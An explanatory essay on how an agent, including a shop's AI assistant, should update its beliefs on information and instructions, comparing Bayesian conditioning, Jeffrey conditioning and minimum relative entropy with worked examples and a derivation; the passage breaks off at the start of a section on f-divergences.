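# How an AI system should update its beliefs on instructions and other constraints: minimum relative entropy and Bayesian conditioning

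## Observing an event and accepting a constraint

Belief updating is the change an agent makes to its probabilities when it takes in new information. The standard rule, Bayesian conditioning, applies when the agent learns that an event has happened. Its best-known rival, minimum relative entropy updating (MRE), applies when the information is a condition that the new probabilities must satisfy. MRE picks the probability distribution closest to the old one among all those that satisfy the condition. Statisticians, physicists and philosophers have disagreed since the 1970s about how the two rules are related. The dispute matters for AI systems because people direct them largely through instructions, specifications and corrections, many of which look more like conditions to satisfy than reports of events.

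### Conditioning

Consider a finite list of possibilities, exactly one of which is true. The agent's prior, P, gives each possibility a probability between 0 and 1, and these probabilities sum to 1. An event is any set of possibilities, and its probability is the sum of its members' probabilities. For one roll of a fair die, the possibilities are the numbers 1 to 6, each with prior probability 1/6. The event "the roll is odd" is the set {1, 3, 5}, which has probability 1/2.

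Suppose the agent learns that the roll was odd, and nothing else. Conditioning strikes out 2, 4 and 6 and rescales the rest so that it sums to 1 again:

P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E)

Here E is the event the agent has learned, A is any event, and P(E) must be above zero. The probability of a 5 rises from 1/6 to (1/6)/(1/2) = 1/3, and the probability of a 4 drops to 0. Faces 1, 3 and 5 remain equally likely, because conditioning always preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the outcomes in E.

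Conditioning on an event E is correct only if the agent learns E and nothing else. *Probability Update* (Grove and Halpern, 1997) attaches the same proviso to the rule, and Richard Jeffrey's *Bayesianism with a Human Face* turns it into the theorem that a change of belief amounts to conditioning on E exactly when the agent is now certain of E and its probabilities given E are the same as before. Suppose an agent hears that a die roll was "odd" from a friend who especially likes to announce fives. The agent may be certain that the roll was odd, but its odds among 1, 3 and 5 ought to move towards 5, so conditioning on "odd" alone gives the wrong answer.

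### Information that is not an event

Now suppose someone tells the agent that the die is loaded and that its average roll is 5. No set of faces corresponds to this information, and a roll of 3 neither verifies nor refutes it. Conditioning the uniform prior on {5}, {4, 6} or {4, 5, 6} would bring the average to 5, and no other event would do so. But each of these events excludes faces that the informant did not exclude, since a die with an average of 5 can still show a 1.

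Conditioning fails for a simpler reason when the constraint is "P(rain) is 0.7". If the only possible outcomes are "rain" and "no rain", an agent can condition on rain, which makes its probability of rain 1, on no rain, which makes it 0, or on the certain event that one of the two happens, which leaves it unchanged. The agent therefore can't reach 0.7 by conditioning unless it started there.

An agent that can't condition on a constraint may be able to do so if it uses a longer list of possibilities. Gaifman and Vasudevan (2011), in *Deceptive updating and minimal information methods*, consider an agent that believes a coin lands on one side a third of the time and then sees the average result of 100 tosses. That average is an event on the list of all possible sequences of 100 tosses, so the agent can condition on it. But if the agent treats the tosses as independent and has no doubt about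 the coin's bias, conditioning on past tosses doesn't change its probability for the next one. Grove and Halpern prefer to extend the list with the things the informant might have said. The agent then needs probabilities for all those possible messages, and it may have no good way to get them.

### Constraints as sets of distributions

The alternative is to keep the original list and change what counts as information. A constraint is the set of probability distributions that the information allows. For the loaded die, this set contains the infinitely many distributions Q with 1·Q(1) + 2·Q(2) + … + 6·Q(6) = 5.

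An observation can also be expressed as a constraint on probabilities. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2026) represents the news that E happened as the set of distributions Q with Q(E) = 1, and then allows values other than 1. In its running example, a doctor is unsure whether a treatment will bring a patient no, partial or complete improvement. An AI-assisted assessment reports that 80% of similar patients improved at least partly. This report picks out the distributions that give "partial" and "complete" a combined probability of 0.8, even though it is not itself an event defined by the three outcomes.

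| Statement | Condition on the new distribution Q |
|---|---|
| The roll was odd | Q(odd) = 1 |
| The probability of rain is 0.7 | Q(rain) = 0.7 |
| The chance of rain is between 60% and 70% | 0.6 ≤ Q(rain) ≤ 0.7 |
| If it rains, the train is late with probability 3/4 | Q(rain and late) = 0.75 × Q(rain) |
| A is at least twice as likely as B | Q(A) ≥ 2 × Q(B) |
| The average roll is 5 | the expected value of the roll under Q is 5 |

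Van Fraassen (1981), in *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics*, points out that certainties, probabilities, conditional probabilities and odds can all be rewritten as constraints on the expected value of some quantity, like the one in the last row. For instance, rain has probability 0.7 if a quantity that equals 1 when it rains and 0 when it does not has expected value 0.7.

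Some useful information yields no constraint on a probability distribution. The physicist E. T. Jaynes called a piece of information "testable" if, for any proposed distribution, a procedure can determine whether the distribution agrees with it. The statement that a quantity has a 90% probability of exceeding 10 is testable. *Prior Probabilities* (Jaynes, 1968) contrasts this with the news that someone named Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that the quantity might exceed 100. That news is relevant to anyone who respects Jones's judgement, but it isn't testable, because nobody can say which distributions it rules out.

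### Jeffrey conditioning

For one family of constraints, there is a natural way to update that needs no notion of distance. Jeffrey arrived at it because he doubted that observation always ends in certainty. In the chapter *Decision*, he describes how he and his wife saw a man on Broadway who turned out to be Mayor Dinkins. The police, the cameramen and the fact that it was campaign season all helped to persuade them. Their probabilities changed, but they could not have named any sensory proposition, certain in itself, on which they had conditioned.

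Jeffrey's rule starts from a partition, a division of the possibilities into cells C₁, C₂, … that do not overlap and leave nothing out. Experience, or an informant, gives each cell a new probability qᵢ. The agent keeps its old probabilities within each cell in proportion:

Q(A) = q₁·P(A | C₁) + q₂·P(A | C₂) + …

Suppose an agent's prior probability of rain is 0.4, and it thinks the train will be late with probability 0.5 if it rains and 0.1 if it does not. Its prior probability of a late train is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26. The agent then accepts a forecast that gives rain a probability of 0.7. Jeffrey conditioning gives 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38 for a late train. If the forecast had given rain a probability of 1, the result would have been 0.5, the same as ordinary conditioning on rain.

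Like conditioning, the rule assumes that the information doesn't change the probabilities conditional on each cell. A forecast of a violent storm might raise both the probability of rain and the probability of a late train given rain, and the calculation above would then be wrong.

### Relative entropy and MRE

Jeffrey conditioning is silent about the loaded die, because an average of 5 does not fix the probability of any cell. A general rule needs some way to rank the distributions that satisfy the constraint, and the usual choice is relative entropy, also known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

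D(Q ‖ P) = sum over all possibilities of Q × log(Q / P)

If Q gives a possibility probability zero, that possibility adds nothing to the sum. If Q gives positive probability to a possibility that P had ruled out, the sum is infinite. Relative entropy is zero when Q equals P and positive otherwise. D(Q ‖ P) and D(P ‖ Q) generally differ, so relative entropy is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Here the new distribution, Q, comes first and supplies the weights.

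Under MRE, the agent adopts the distribution Q that satisfies the constraint and has the least relative entropy from P. If P already satisfies the constraint, the agent keeps P.

Relative entropy ranks the distributions for the die that have an average of 5. Measured from the uniform prior with natural logarithms, it is 1.79 for a die that always lands on 5, 1.10 if the probability is split equally between 4 and 6, and 0.69 if it is split equally among 4, 5 and 6. The minimum is 0.42, for a distribution that gives the faces from 1 to 6 probabilities of roughly 0.02, 0.04, 0.07, 0.14, 0.25 and 0.48. Every face keeps some probability, and the probabilities rise smoothly from 1 to 6.

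When the prior is uniform, as it is here, MRE gives the same result as the principle of maximum entropy. The entropy of a distribution Q, H(Q) = − sum of Q × log Q, measures how spread out Q is. For a uniform prior P over n possibilities, D(Q ‖ P) = log n − H(Q), so among the distributions that satisfy the constraint, the one with the least relative entropy is also the most spread out.

If a constraint only fixes the probabilities of the cells of a partition, MRE gives the same result as Jeffrey conditioning. If it gives one cell probability 1, both rules give the ordinary conditional distribution. In the train example, Jeffrey conditioning raises the probability of rain to 0.7, and the new distribution has a relative entropy of 0.18 from the prior. An agent could also reach 0.7 by putting all the extra probability on "rain and late", but the relative entropy would be 0.25.

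This agreement supports MRE, but it does not by itself single out relative entropy, because other measures also agree with conditioning. Dominiak and colleagues prove that the f-divergences, a family of measures, all give Jeffrey's answer when the constraint fixes the probability of a single event. Two agents who use different f-divergences can still reach different posteriors when the information is a comparison, such as "A is at least twice as likely as B".

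The same procedure has several names. Grove and Halpern call it minimising cross-entropy, van Fraassen calls it the Infomin Principle, and Caticha (2010), in *Entropic Inference*, reverses the sign and calls it maximum relative entropy. Dominiak and colleagues use "KL divergence" only when the prior is the first argument, and call MRE's measure "reverse KL".

### A short history

Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced relative entropy in 1951 as a measure of information. In 1957 Jaynes proposed maximum entropy as a rule for assigning probabilities from partial knowledge, with statistical mechanics as his main application. Jeffrey published his rule in 1965, in *The Logic of Decision*. In 1980 P. M. Williams argued that minimising relative information is the correct general principle for changing probabilities, with conditioning as a special case. Van Fraassen, who had been sympathetic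 to that view, replied a year later with the Judy Benjamin problem. In it, a lost soldier receives a conditional probability by radio, and minimising relative entropy shifts her beliefs in a direction that most people find odd.

Jaynes may not have defended MRE. Gaifman and Vasudevan argue that he used maximum entropy to choose priors but never to update them. On their reading, an agent picks a prior by maximum entropy, conditions on events as they come in, and discards the prior if the evidence shows that the original constraints were incomplete. One of Jaynes's examples follows this pattern. X-ray experiments determine the average value of a function of an impurity atom's position in a crystal, and maximum entropy turns that average into a prior over positions. Jaynes then treats a count of reflected neutrons as data and updates the prior by Bayes' theorem.

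Even in the crystal example, someone had to decide to turn an average over past measurements into a condition on the probabilities. *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle* (1996), by the philosopher Jos Uffink, treats that decision as a separate rule, applied before the maximisation. The information consists of data, from which the analyst constructs the constraint.

### An instruction to an assistant

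An AI system that receives an instruction faces the same decision. Suppose a shop's AI assistant handles customers' messages, and its instructions include some examples of complaints. Below the examples, the manager adds a line: "treat all such requests as refunds". A customer then writes that her kettle arrived cracked. Without the new line, the assistant would give a probability of 0.6 that she wants her money back and 0.4 that she wants a replacement.

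The assistant could treat the line as evidence of what the customer wants. The manager knows the customers, and would be more likely to write it if people with cracked kettles tend to want refunds. If the assistant thinks the line is three times as probable if the customer wants a refund as if she wants a replacement, the odds go from 3:2 to 9:2 and the probability of a refund rises to 0.82, which still leaves some reason to ask her.

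The assistant could also take the line as a constraint, Q(refund) = 1. MRE and conditioning then give the same probabilities, but the assistant becomes certain of something the manager may not have meant to assert. If the customer then writes "please just send another one", the assistant will already have given that wish a probability of zero. The manager may only have wanted to constrain what the assistant does, in which case it should open a refund and keep its probability that the customer wants one at 0.6.

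Philosophers had the same disagreement over the soldier's radio message. Van Fraassen treats the message as a constraint on her beliefs, which Grove and Halpern paraphrase as the order "Make your beliefs be such that this is true!" Grove and Halpern suggest reading it instead as a factual statement about what headquarters believes, which the soldier can then weigh. Caticha sides with van Fraassen and defines all information as a constraint on rational beliefs, but allows that a rational agent must use judgement before accepting one. For sources the agent only partly trusts, Dominiak and colleagues propose a weighted average of the prior and the constrained posterior. With equal weights, the assistant would arrive at 0.8, very near the 0.82 it reached by weighing the evidence. But the equal weights only set how far the assistant defers to the manager. The 0.82 rests on a judgement about when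 a manager would write such a line, which the assistant could check against other things it knows about the shop.

The manager's wording does not determine which of these the assistant should do. Conditioning and MRE cannot determine it either, because each can be applied only after someone has decided what the line is information about.

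## Deciding what an instruction says

Grammar is a poor guide to what the shop's manager is telling the assistant. "We refund cracked kettles" could be a report of what the shop usually does or a polite order to do it. The manager might send at least six kinds of message.

| Kind of message | Example | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Report of fact | "We have no blue kettles left" | the state of the stock |
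| Statistical statement | "Three in four customers with cracked kettles want a refund" | customers in general |
| Conditional statement | "If the box is dented, the courier broke the kettle" | how two facts go together |
| Stipulation | "Assume delivery takes five days" | the premises of one piece of work |
| Order | "Refund anyone whose kettle arrives cracked" | what the assistant may do |
| Correction | "No, she wanted a replacement" | an earlier output, belief or instruction |

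The report of fact is the easiest to interpret. If the assistant trusts the manager about the stock, it conditions on there being no blue kettles. Strictly, it has observed only that he wrote the sentence. This matters if he may be mistaken, or if he mentions the stock only in certain circumstances.

Conditional statements, such as "if the box is dented, the courier broke the kettle", are hard to update on. If the assistant conditions on the event "the box is intact or the courier broke the kettle", it removes only possibilities in which the box is dented. It would then think a dent less likely, although the manager said nothing about how often boxes arrive dented. McNamara (2024) notes that both ordinary and Jeffrey conditioning seem to give counterintuitive results in cases involving conditionals, and quotes the philosopher Brian Skyrms's 1980 complaint that Bayesians "have no clear conception"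 of what updating on a conditional might be.

### Orders and corrections

An order limits what the assistant may do, and is neither true nor false. Before the manager writes "refund anyone whose kettle arrives cracked", the assistant may send a refund, send a new kettle or ask the customer which she would like. Afterwards it may only send the refund. The content of the order gives no information about what the customer wants.

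The manager's act of giving the order is an event, distinct from the order's content, and the assistant can condition on it. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 10% chance that the shop has run out of kettles, and that the manager would give this order with probability 0.5 if the shop has run out and 0.05 if it has not. The probability that the shop has run out then rises to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.045), or about 0.53. The assistant should therefore be cautious about promising anyone a new kettle, even though the manager did not mention stock. Orders can also be evidence of what the person giving them wants, which raises separate problems.

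An assistant can do damage if it mistakes an order for a constraint on its beliefs. If it reads "do not tell customers that the kettle is dangerous" as a restriction on what it writes, its beliefs about the kettle stay the same, and when a customer reports sparks, it can still pass the complaint to someone who can act on it. If it instead sets the probability of danger to zero, it cannot learn from the sparks, because conditioning never raises a probability from zero.

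Corrections tend to mean several things at once. Suppose an assistant refunds a customer and the manager replies, "No, she wanted a replacement." This is a report about one customer, and presumably also an order to undo the refund. It may also show that the assistant's way of reading messages is faulty. If the customer told the manager by telephone, the assistant had no way of knowing and should treat the next customer as before. If she had asked for a new kettle in her message, the assistant misread her and will probably misread others.

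### Reporting a belief or commanding one

Some instructions state a probability. Suppose the manager writes, "it's 80% likely that she wants a refund". If we treat this as van Fraassen treats the lost soldier's radio message, it is a command to assign a probability of 0.8. Grove and Halpern object that headquarters seems to be trying to give the soldier true and useful information. The odds in the message are not the soldier's own when it arrives, so the message is false as a statement about her beliefs. It can be true if it describes what headquarters believes, and she can then condition on the fact that headquarters believes it. Grove and Halpern show that, with some further assumptions, this gives the answer most people expect.

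The two readings can lead to different probabilities when the recipient knows something the sender does not. Suppose the manager has seen only the subject line of the customer's message, while the assistant has read all of it, including "I need a kettle by Friday". If the instruction is a command to have a probability of 0.8, the assistant must comply despite what it has read, but if the instruction only tells it the manager's opinion, it can take into account that he had not read about Friday, and may well end up below 0.5.

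The factual reading takes more work. Grove and Halpern list some of what the soldier would need to consider: what she knows about the beliefs and knowledge of headquarters, how headquarters expected her to react, and what else it could have sent. If other messages were possible, headquarters' choice to send this one first might itself be informative. She also has to decide how far to trust headquarters. They make that a separate assumption because, given only the story, she might think headquarters has no reliable information and ignore it. They admit that there may be several equally natural ways to fill in these details, with different answers, or no natural way at all. MRE avoids these choices, which is a large part of its appeal. Grove and Halpern conclude that nobody should apply such a rule merely because the information is in the right form.

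I would not conclude that the command reading is always wrong, and neither do they.

An insurer might tell an AI system to price every policy on an accident rate of 2%, perhaps because a regulator has fixed the figure. This instruction is a stipulation, because the system has to calculate as if the rate were 2% but doesn't have to believe that it is. The system would disobey if it treated the 2% as testimony, averaged it with its own estimate of 3% and used 2.5%.

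### Learning and supposing

Skyrms (1987), in *Updating, supposing, and maxent*, argues that much of the controversy over maximum entropy comes from confusing two tasks, updating an agent's probabilities when it learns something and working out what the chances would be on some supposition. He judges methods of updating by dynamic coherence, which an agent has if nobody can exploit the way its betting odds change to guarantee it a loss, and finds that maximum entropy falls short. For supposing, he thinks maximum entropy is reasonable, provided that the set of allowed distributions is closed and convex, meaning that it includes its own boundary and every mixture of its members. He adds that the features that make it suitable for supposing also make it unsuitable for learning.

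The loaded die shows why the jobs might need different rules. For an average roll of 5, MRE gave a 6 a probability of 0.48. That is a sensible answer for someone who supposes that a fair die had this average and wants to change the other chances as little as possible. But someone who learns that a real die has this average should ask why. Suppose all loaded dice in circulation have a weight behind the 1, which makes a 6 more likely and leaves the four sides equally likely. The average is then 3.5 + 2.5 × (P(6) − P(1)), so an average of 5 requires P(6) to exceed P(1) by 0.6, which means P(6) must be at least 0.6. A defender of MRE could fairly answer that what the agent knows about loaded dice is a further constraint and belongs in the calculation, but this concedes that the agent needed to know more than the average.

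A stipulation can call for either indicative or subjunctive supposition, a distinction Eva, Shear and Fitelson discuss in *Four Approaches to Supposition*. Suppose the manager writes "assume her warranty has run out". He might want the assistant to add this to what it believes, in which case it might infer that she bought the kettle years ago. Or he might want to know what the shop would have charged her had the warranty run out, in which case the assistant should not change its belief about when she bought it. Elstein and Williams (2014) argue in *Suppositions, Revisions and Decisions* that conditional chance is the norm for subjunctive supposition, which fits the role that Skyrms leaves to maximum entropy. With either kind, the assistant should drop the assumption when the work is done.

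Conditioning gives the same answer, P(A | E), whether you suppose an event E or learn that it happened. Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, tested whether people's judgements follow this pattern. In each of their first two experiments, 40 Princeton undergraduates looked briefly through decks of 20 cards, each showing a dog or a duck and a green or yellow square. Each participant then drew a card face down. For half of the participants, the experimenter uncovered one part of the card, say the dog, and asked how likely the square was to be green. The others saw none of the card and judged how likely the square was to be green, supposing that the card showed a dog. Each of them answered the same questions as a partner in the first group.

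The people who saw part of the card were more accurate than those who only supposed. Their average errors were 0.09 and 0.16 respectively in the first experiment, and 0.13 and 0.21 in the second, which used more lopsided decks. In each experiment, the learner did better than the supposer in 16 of the 20 pairs.

In a third experiment, 60 new students judged results from the 1992 US presidential election. One group saw on a website whether Bill Clinton had won or lost a swing state, then estimated the probability that he had the same result in another. A second group only supposed the first result, and a control group judged the second state on its own. The average estimates were 0.64 after learning, 0.53 after supposing and 0.51 in the control group, so supposing a result made almost no difference. Zhao and colleagues also scored each estimate by its squared distance from the truth, where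 lower is better. Learners scored 0.18, while supposers scored 0.25, the same as someone who answered 0.5 every time.

The participants were small groups of students at one university, and they learned or supposed events, not constraints, so the results neither support nor undermine MRE. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the supposers could not imagine what they would think if they really believed the first result. If so, an assistant's designer who asks staff to suppose that a customer wrote a certain message, and then to estimate how likely a refund is, will probably get answers too close to the staff's general view of customers. It would be better to show the staff real messages.

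### Turning data into a constraint

Many instructions contain examples or figures from records. Suppose the manager pastes in the last three complaints about cracked kettles, all from customers who wanted refunds. The usual way to turn data into a constraint is to set the expected value of a quantity equal to its observed average. Here that means Q(refund) = 1, which leaves zero probability that the fourth customer wants a new kettle.

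Uffink objects in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle* that setting the expected value equal to the observed value is only one of several ways to get constraints from data, and that the others lead maximum entropy to very different probabilities. He finds Jaynes's argument for this usual rule unsatisfactory, and holds that the choice of rule is crucial to whether maximum entropy conflicts with conditioning at all. In *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)*, a page of notes from 2006 that he has since updated, the statistician Cosma Shalizi calls the usual rule "completely unmotivated in logic or probability theory". He thinks it seems plausible because people picture distributions with a single sharp peak, where the average is close to the most probable value. Some models of random networks have two peaks, with the average in the deep valley between them. Setting the expected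 value of such a model to match an observed network can result in a model that would almost never produce that network.

A commenter on the blog post *the zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates* points to a simpler counterexample, Laplace's rule of succession. If an agent starts with a uniform prior over the share of customers who want refunds and then sees s refunds in n cases, it should expect the next customer to want one with probability (s + 1)/(n + 2). After three refunds in three cases, that probability is 0.8, even though the observed share is 1.

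Caticha, who defends entropic methods, accepts much of this. He insists that sample averages are data and expected values are not, and blames the errors on misuse of the method. If the agent knows that a quantity f is relevant but not what its expected value is, he leaves the value open and estimates it by Bayes' theorem. His estimate is

expected value of f = sample average of f − (1/n) × (d log p(λ) / dλ)

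where λ is the parameter that maximum entropy attaches to the constraint and p(λ) is the agent's prior for it. In the refund case, a uniform prior over the share turns this formula into Laplace's (s + 1)/(n + 2). The correction shrinks as the sample grows. After 300 refunds in 300 cases the probability is 0.997, and little harm comes from calling it 1.

Caticha also points out that anyone with the data can average its squares or cubes too, and nothing in the data determines which average to impose as a constraint. If the three complaints all arrived on a Tuesday, for example, the assistant should not conclude that every complaint does. *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (2024) likewise treats constraints on expected values and direct observations of a sample as two forms of information, and requires a general method to handle both.

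### Caticha's four kinds of constraint

To avoid such mistakes, Caticha sorts constraints by whether the agent knows that a quantity is relevant to its question and whether it knows the quantity's expected value.

In the best case, A, it knows both. Even then, its predictions are reliable only if the constraints capture everything relevant to the question. For example, the expected energy of a gas is enough to work out its temperature, but not the position of a particular molecule.

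In case B, the agent knows that the quantity matters but doesn't know its value. Caticha thinks this is the most common situation in physics, where nobody knows the expected energy. An instruction can put an assistant in the same position. If the assistant is told "Whether they want a refund depends on how old the kettle is", it knows that the kettle's age matters but not what the age is, and it should look for the age in its records.

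Conversely, in case C the agent knows a value but not whether it is relevant. For example, the manager might mention that customers who complain have spent £60 on average. Caticha would still impose the constraint, because that is the best the agent can do with what it knows, but he doesn't guarantee that the predictions will be good. In case D, the agent knows neither the relevance nor the value, so it has no information to use and should impose no constraint.

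Caticha's scheme is useful for instructions because an agent can easily mistake a precise figure for a relevant one. But the scheme doesn't help the agent decide whether the figure applies to the case at hand.

### Peterson the Scandinavian

"Three in four customers with cracked kettles want a refund" describes a proportion of a group, but the assistant has to answer one customer. *Against conditionalization* (Bacchus, Kyburg and Thalos, 1990) uses an example of this sort, and the philosopher Jon Williamson repeats it in *In Defence of Objective Bayesianism* (2010) to argue for maximum entropy over conditioning.

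An agent is certain that Peterson is a Scandinavian, and gives probability 0.2 to his being a Swede and 0.8 to his being a Norwegian. It then learns that 80% of all Scandinavians are Swedes, a claim it had thought only 20% likely to be true.

| | 80% of Scandinavians are Swedes | Some other share are Swedes |
|---|---|---|
| Peterson is a Swede | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Peterson is a Norwegian | 0.1 | 0.7 |

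Conditioning on the statistic gives a probability of 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 that Peterson is a Swede. Williamson instead treats the statistic as the constraint Q(Swede) = 0.8, so maximum entropy gives 0.8. He considers 0.8 quite right and 0.5 quite wrong.

But the 0.8 comes entirely from the constraint. If the assistant's designer had written the news as "the statistic is true with probability 1", MRE would have given 0.5, just as conditioning does. So the disagreement is over inferring a probability for Peterson from a share of Scandinavians.

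A defender of conditioning can reply that the prior was badly set. Lewis argues in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* that an agent's belief should match a chance it knows. If 80% of Scandinavians are Swedes and Peterson is a Scandinavian picked at random, the chance that he is a Swede is 0.8. The first column of the table should then have been 0.16 and 0.04, and conditioning would have given 0.8. Williamson holds that subjective Bayesianism doesn't require anyone to have such a prior, and that 0.8 is the right default even without random sampling. He is correct that the probability axioms alone don't require it. But a Bayesian who also accepts Lewis's principle must set the prior that way, so for her the example shows only that a bad prior leads to a bad posterior.

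The prior in the table may be reasonable. Suppose the agent met Peterson in Oslo, and thinks that such a meeting is four times as likely with a Norwegian as with a Swede. If 80% of Scandinavians are Swedes, the meeting place lowers the odds that he is a Swede from 4:1 to 1:1, which is a probability of 0.5. (The second column also fits, if the alternative is that about 36% of Scandinavians are Swedes.) An agent that moves to 0.8 ignores what it learned from meeting him in Oslo. Similarly, the assistant should start from three in four only if all it knows about the customer is that her kettle is cracked.

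### Questions to ask of an instruction

A designer can't anticipate every instruction a manager will write, but can have the system, or the people writing the instructions, work through some questions. These questions can be applied to the earlier example, "treat all such requests as refunds."

1. **Could it be false?** If a colleague could reply "no, most of them want replacements", the line is at least partly a statement. If the only sensible objection is "no, let's not", it is an order.
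2. **What is it about?** It might concern this customer, customers in general, the manager's opinion or the assistant's conduct. "Treat" suggests conduct.
3. **What should happen if the customer contradicts it?** If the manager would want the assistant to send a new kettle to a customer who asks for one, he cannot have meant that every customer wants a refund.
4. **What else might he have written, and when?** A line that he pastes into every set of instructions is no evidence about cracked kettles. One that he added this morning might be.
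5. **Who knows more about this case?** The manager knows the shop's policy and its past customers. The assistant has read the message.
6. **Where does any figure come from?** Three examples and three hundred call for different degrees of confidence, and a figure fixed by policy may call for no belief at all.
7. **How long does it last?** It might hold for one reply, for one conversation or until the manager withdraws it.

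If these questions don't settle the matter and the assistant can't ask the manager, it has some reason to read the line as an order. If that reading is wrong, the assistant may send a refund to someone who wanted a kettle, but it can still learn from her reply, which it couldn't do if it had become certain that she wanted a refund.

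## Computing the closest distribution that satisfies the constraint

Once the assistant decides that a message constrains its beliefs, it uses MRE to find the closest distribution that satisfies the constraint. Calculus reduces this search to finding one number for each condition in the constraint.

### Deriving the solution

The first step is to write the constraint as an expected value. For the loaded die, let f(x) be the number on face x. The informant's message then requires f to have an expected value of c = 5. The agent needs the probabilities Q(x) that minimise

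sum of Q(x) × log(Q(x) / P(x))

while satisfying two conditions: the sum of Q(x) × f(x) must equal c, and the sum of Q(x) must equal 1. Lagrange's method attaches a multiplier to each condition, here λ and μ, and combines everything into one expression, the Lagrangian:

L = sum of Q(x) log(Q(x) / P(x)) − λ × (sum of Q(x) f(x) − c) − μ × (sum of Q(x) − 1)

At the minimum, the derivative of L with respect to each Q(x) is zero:

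log(Q(x) / P(x)) + 1 − λf(x) − μ = 0

Solving for Q(x) gives

Q(x) = P(x) × exp(λf(x)) / Z, where Z = sum of P(x) × exp(λf(x))

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Relative entropy is strictly convex in Q, meaning it is shaped like a bowl, so there is only one such point and it is the minimum. *Unification of Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Inference via Plausible Reasoning* (Toda, 2011) relies on the same convexity.

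MRE multiplies each possibility's prior probability by a factor that depends only on f(x), so two possibilities with the same value of f keep the same odds relative to each other. If the constraint contains several conditions, each has its own multiplier λᵢ, and Q(x) is proportional to P(x) × exp(λ₁f₁(x) + λ₂f₂(x) + …). Training a language model with a KL penalty reweights its outputs in the same way, with a reward in place of f.

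It remains to find the λ that gives f the right expected value. There is usually no formula for it, but trial and error works, because the expected value always rises with λ. For the die:

| λ | Average roll |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.50 |
| 0.5 | 4.77 |
| 0.6 | 4.95 |
| 0.63 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 5.43 |

So λ is about 0.63. Each face is therefore exp(0.63), or about 1.88, times as probable as the next lower face, and the probabilities of faces 1 to 6 are 0.021, 0.039, 0.072, 0.136, 0.255 and 0.478. *Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Conditioning Under Extended Space* (Yu, 2025) gives the same answer to five decimal places, and also reaches it by conditioning on very long sequences of rolls.

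### Conditioning as a special case

The formula also applies to the forecast that raised the probability of rain from 0.4 to 0.7. Let f equal 1 when it rains and 0 when it does not. MRE then multiplies the probability of each rainy possibility by 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 and the probability of each dry one by 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, so that the totals become 0.7 and 0.3.

| | Prior | Factor | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
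| Rain, train late | 0.20 | 1.75 | 0.35 |
| Rain, train on time | 0.20 | 1.75 | 0.35 |
| Dry, train late | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Dry, train on time | 0.54 | 0.5 | 0.27 |

The train is late with probability 0.38, the same result as Jeffrey conditioning gives. In general, if the constraint gives each cell Cᵢ of a partition a new probability qᵢ, MRE multiplies the probability of each outcome in that cell by qᵢ / P(Cᵢ), which is Jeffrey's rule.

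Ordinary conditioning needs slightly different treatment because no finite λ makes rain certain. An exponential is never zero, so λ grows without limit as the forecast approaches certainty. Toda therefore sets the probability of everything outside the observed event E to zero first, then minimises over the remaining possibilities. The derivative then has no λf(x) term, so log(Q(x) / P(x)) is the same for every remaining possibility. This means the remaining probabilities keep their old ratios and only need rescaling, so the new probability of an event A is P(A and E) / P(E).

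### Ranges, ties and constraints that cannot hold

Some constraints give a range. If a forecast puts the chance of rain between 60% and 70%, an agent whose prior was 65% keeps it, one at 40% moves to 60%, and one at 80% moves to 70%. Similarly, requiring a die's average to be at least 5 gives the same solution as requiring it to be exactly 5, because the prior average was lower. Dominiak and colleagues prove that all f-divergences give the same answer when the constraint is a range for the probability of one event.

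An agent that starts at 0.4 ends at 0.6 whether the forecast was "60% to 70%" or "60% to 100%", so the top of the range has no effect. Dominiak and colleagues build this behaviour into their axioms by requiring that if a wide range and a narrower one inside it lead to the same belief, any range between the two does too. That is reasonable if the range is all the agent has learned. But a forecaster who says "60% to 70%" probably has something near 65% in mind, and an assistant that thinks so should use 0.65 as its constraint.

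If the constraint is "more than 5", no distribution is the closest to the prior, because an average of 5.01 is closer than 5.1, 5.001 is closer still, and so on. *Reformulation Invariance and the Axiomatic Foundations of Inference* (Trésor, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) gives conditions that avoid this. On a finite list of possibilities, a closest distribution exists if the allowed set is bounded and includes its boundary, and there is only one if the set is also convex. The difficulty is purely technical, and in practice the assistant can read "more than" as "at least".

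No distribution gives an ordinary die an average of 7. As the target approaches 6, MRE puts more probability on the 6, and at exactly 6 it puts all of it there. If the target is above 6, a program that searches for λ will keep raising it without finding a solution. The program should first check that the target lies between the smallest and largest values of f. If it does not, MRE gives no second-best answer, and the assistant has to ask whether the manager made a mistake.

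When a constraint contains an "or", a small change in the prior can make the solution jump. Dominiak and colleagues mention a heart disease calculator that reports a risk of "9% or 17%", depending on a risk factor. Suppose a doctor treats this as a constraint that allows only those two values. If her prior was 12%, MRE moves her to 9%, because its relative entropy from the prior is 0.005, compared with 0.011 for 17%. If her prior was 13%, MRE moves her to 17%, so a change of one percentage point in her prior almost doubles her estimate of the risk. The two values tie at a prior somewhere between 12% and 13%, and Dominiak and colleagues add a tie-breaker, fixed in advance, for such cases.

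The jump is a worse problem than the tie, and the tie-breaker doesn't prevent it. If the patient is as likely as not to have the risk factor, the doctor should believe the risk is 13%, but her constraint allows only 9% or 17%. The set {9%, 17%} leaves out whether the patient has the risk factor, which determines which number applies. She would do better to include the risk factor in her list of possibilities, or to ask the patient about it.

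MRE, like conditioning, cannot raise a probability from zero. If the assistant has become certain that a customer wants a refund and the manager then writes "there's a 30% chance she wants a replacement", every distribution that satisfies the constraint is infinitely far from the prior. Dominiak and colleagues and Trésor and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the prior gives every possibility a positive probability. A designer can satisfy this assumption by never letting the assistant become completely certain. MRE helps a little, because it doesn't reduce a probability to zero unless the constraint requires it.

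### Other distances that agree with Bayes' rule

An f-divergence has the form

sum of P(x) × g(Q(x) / P(x))

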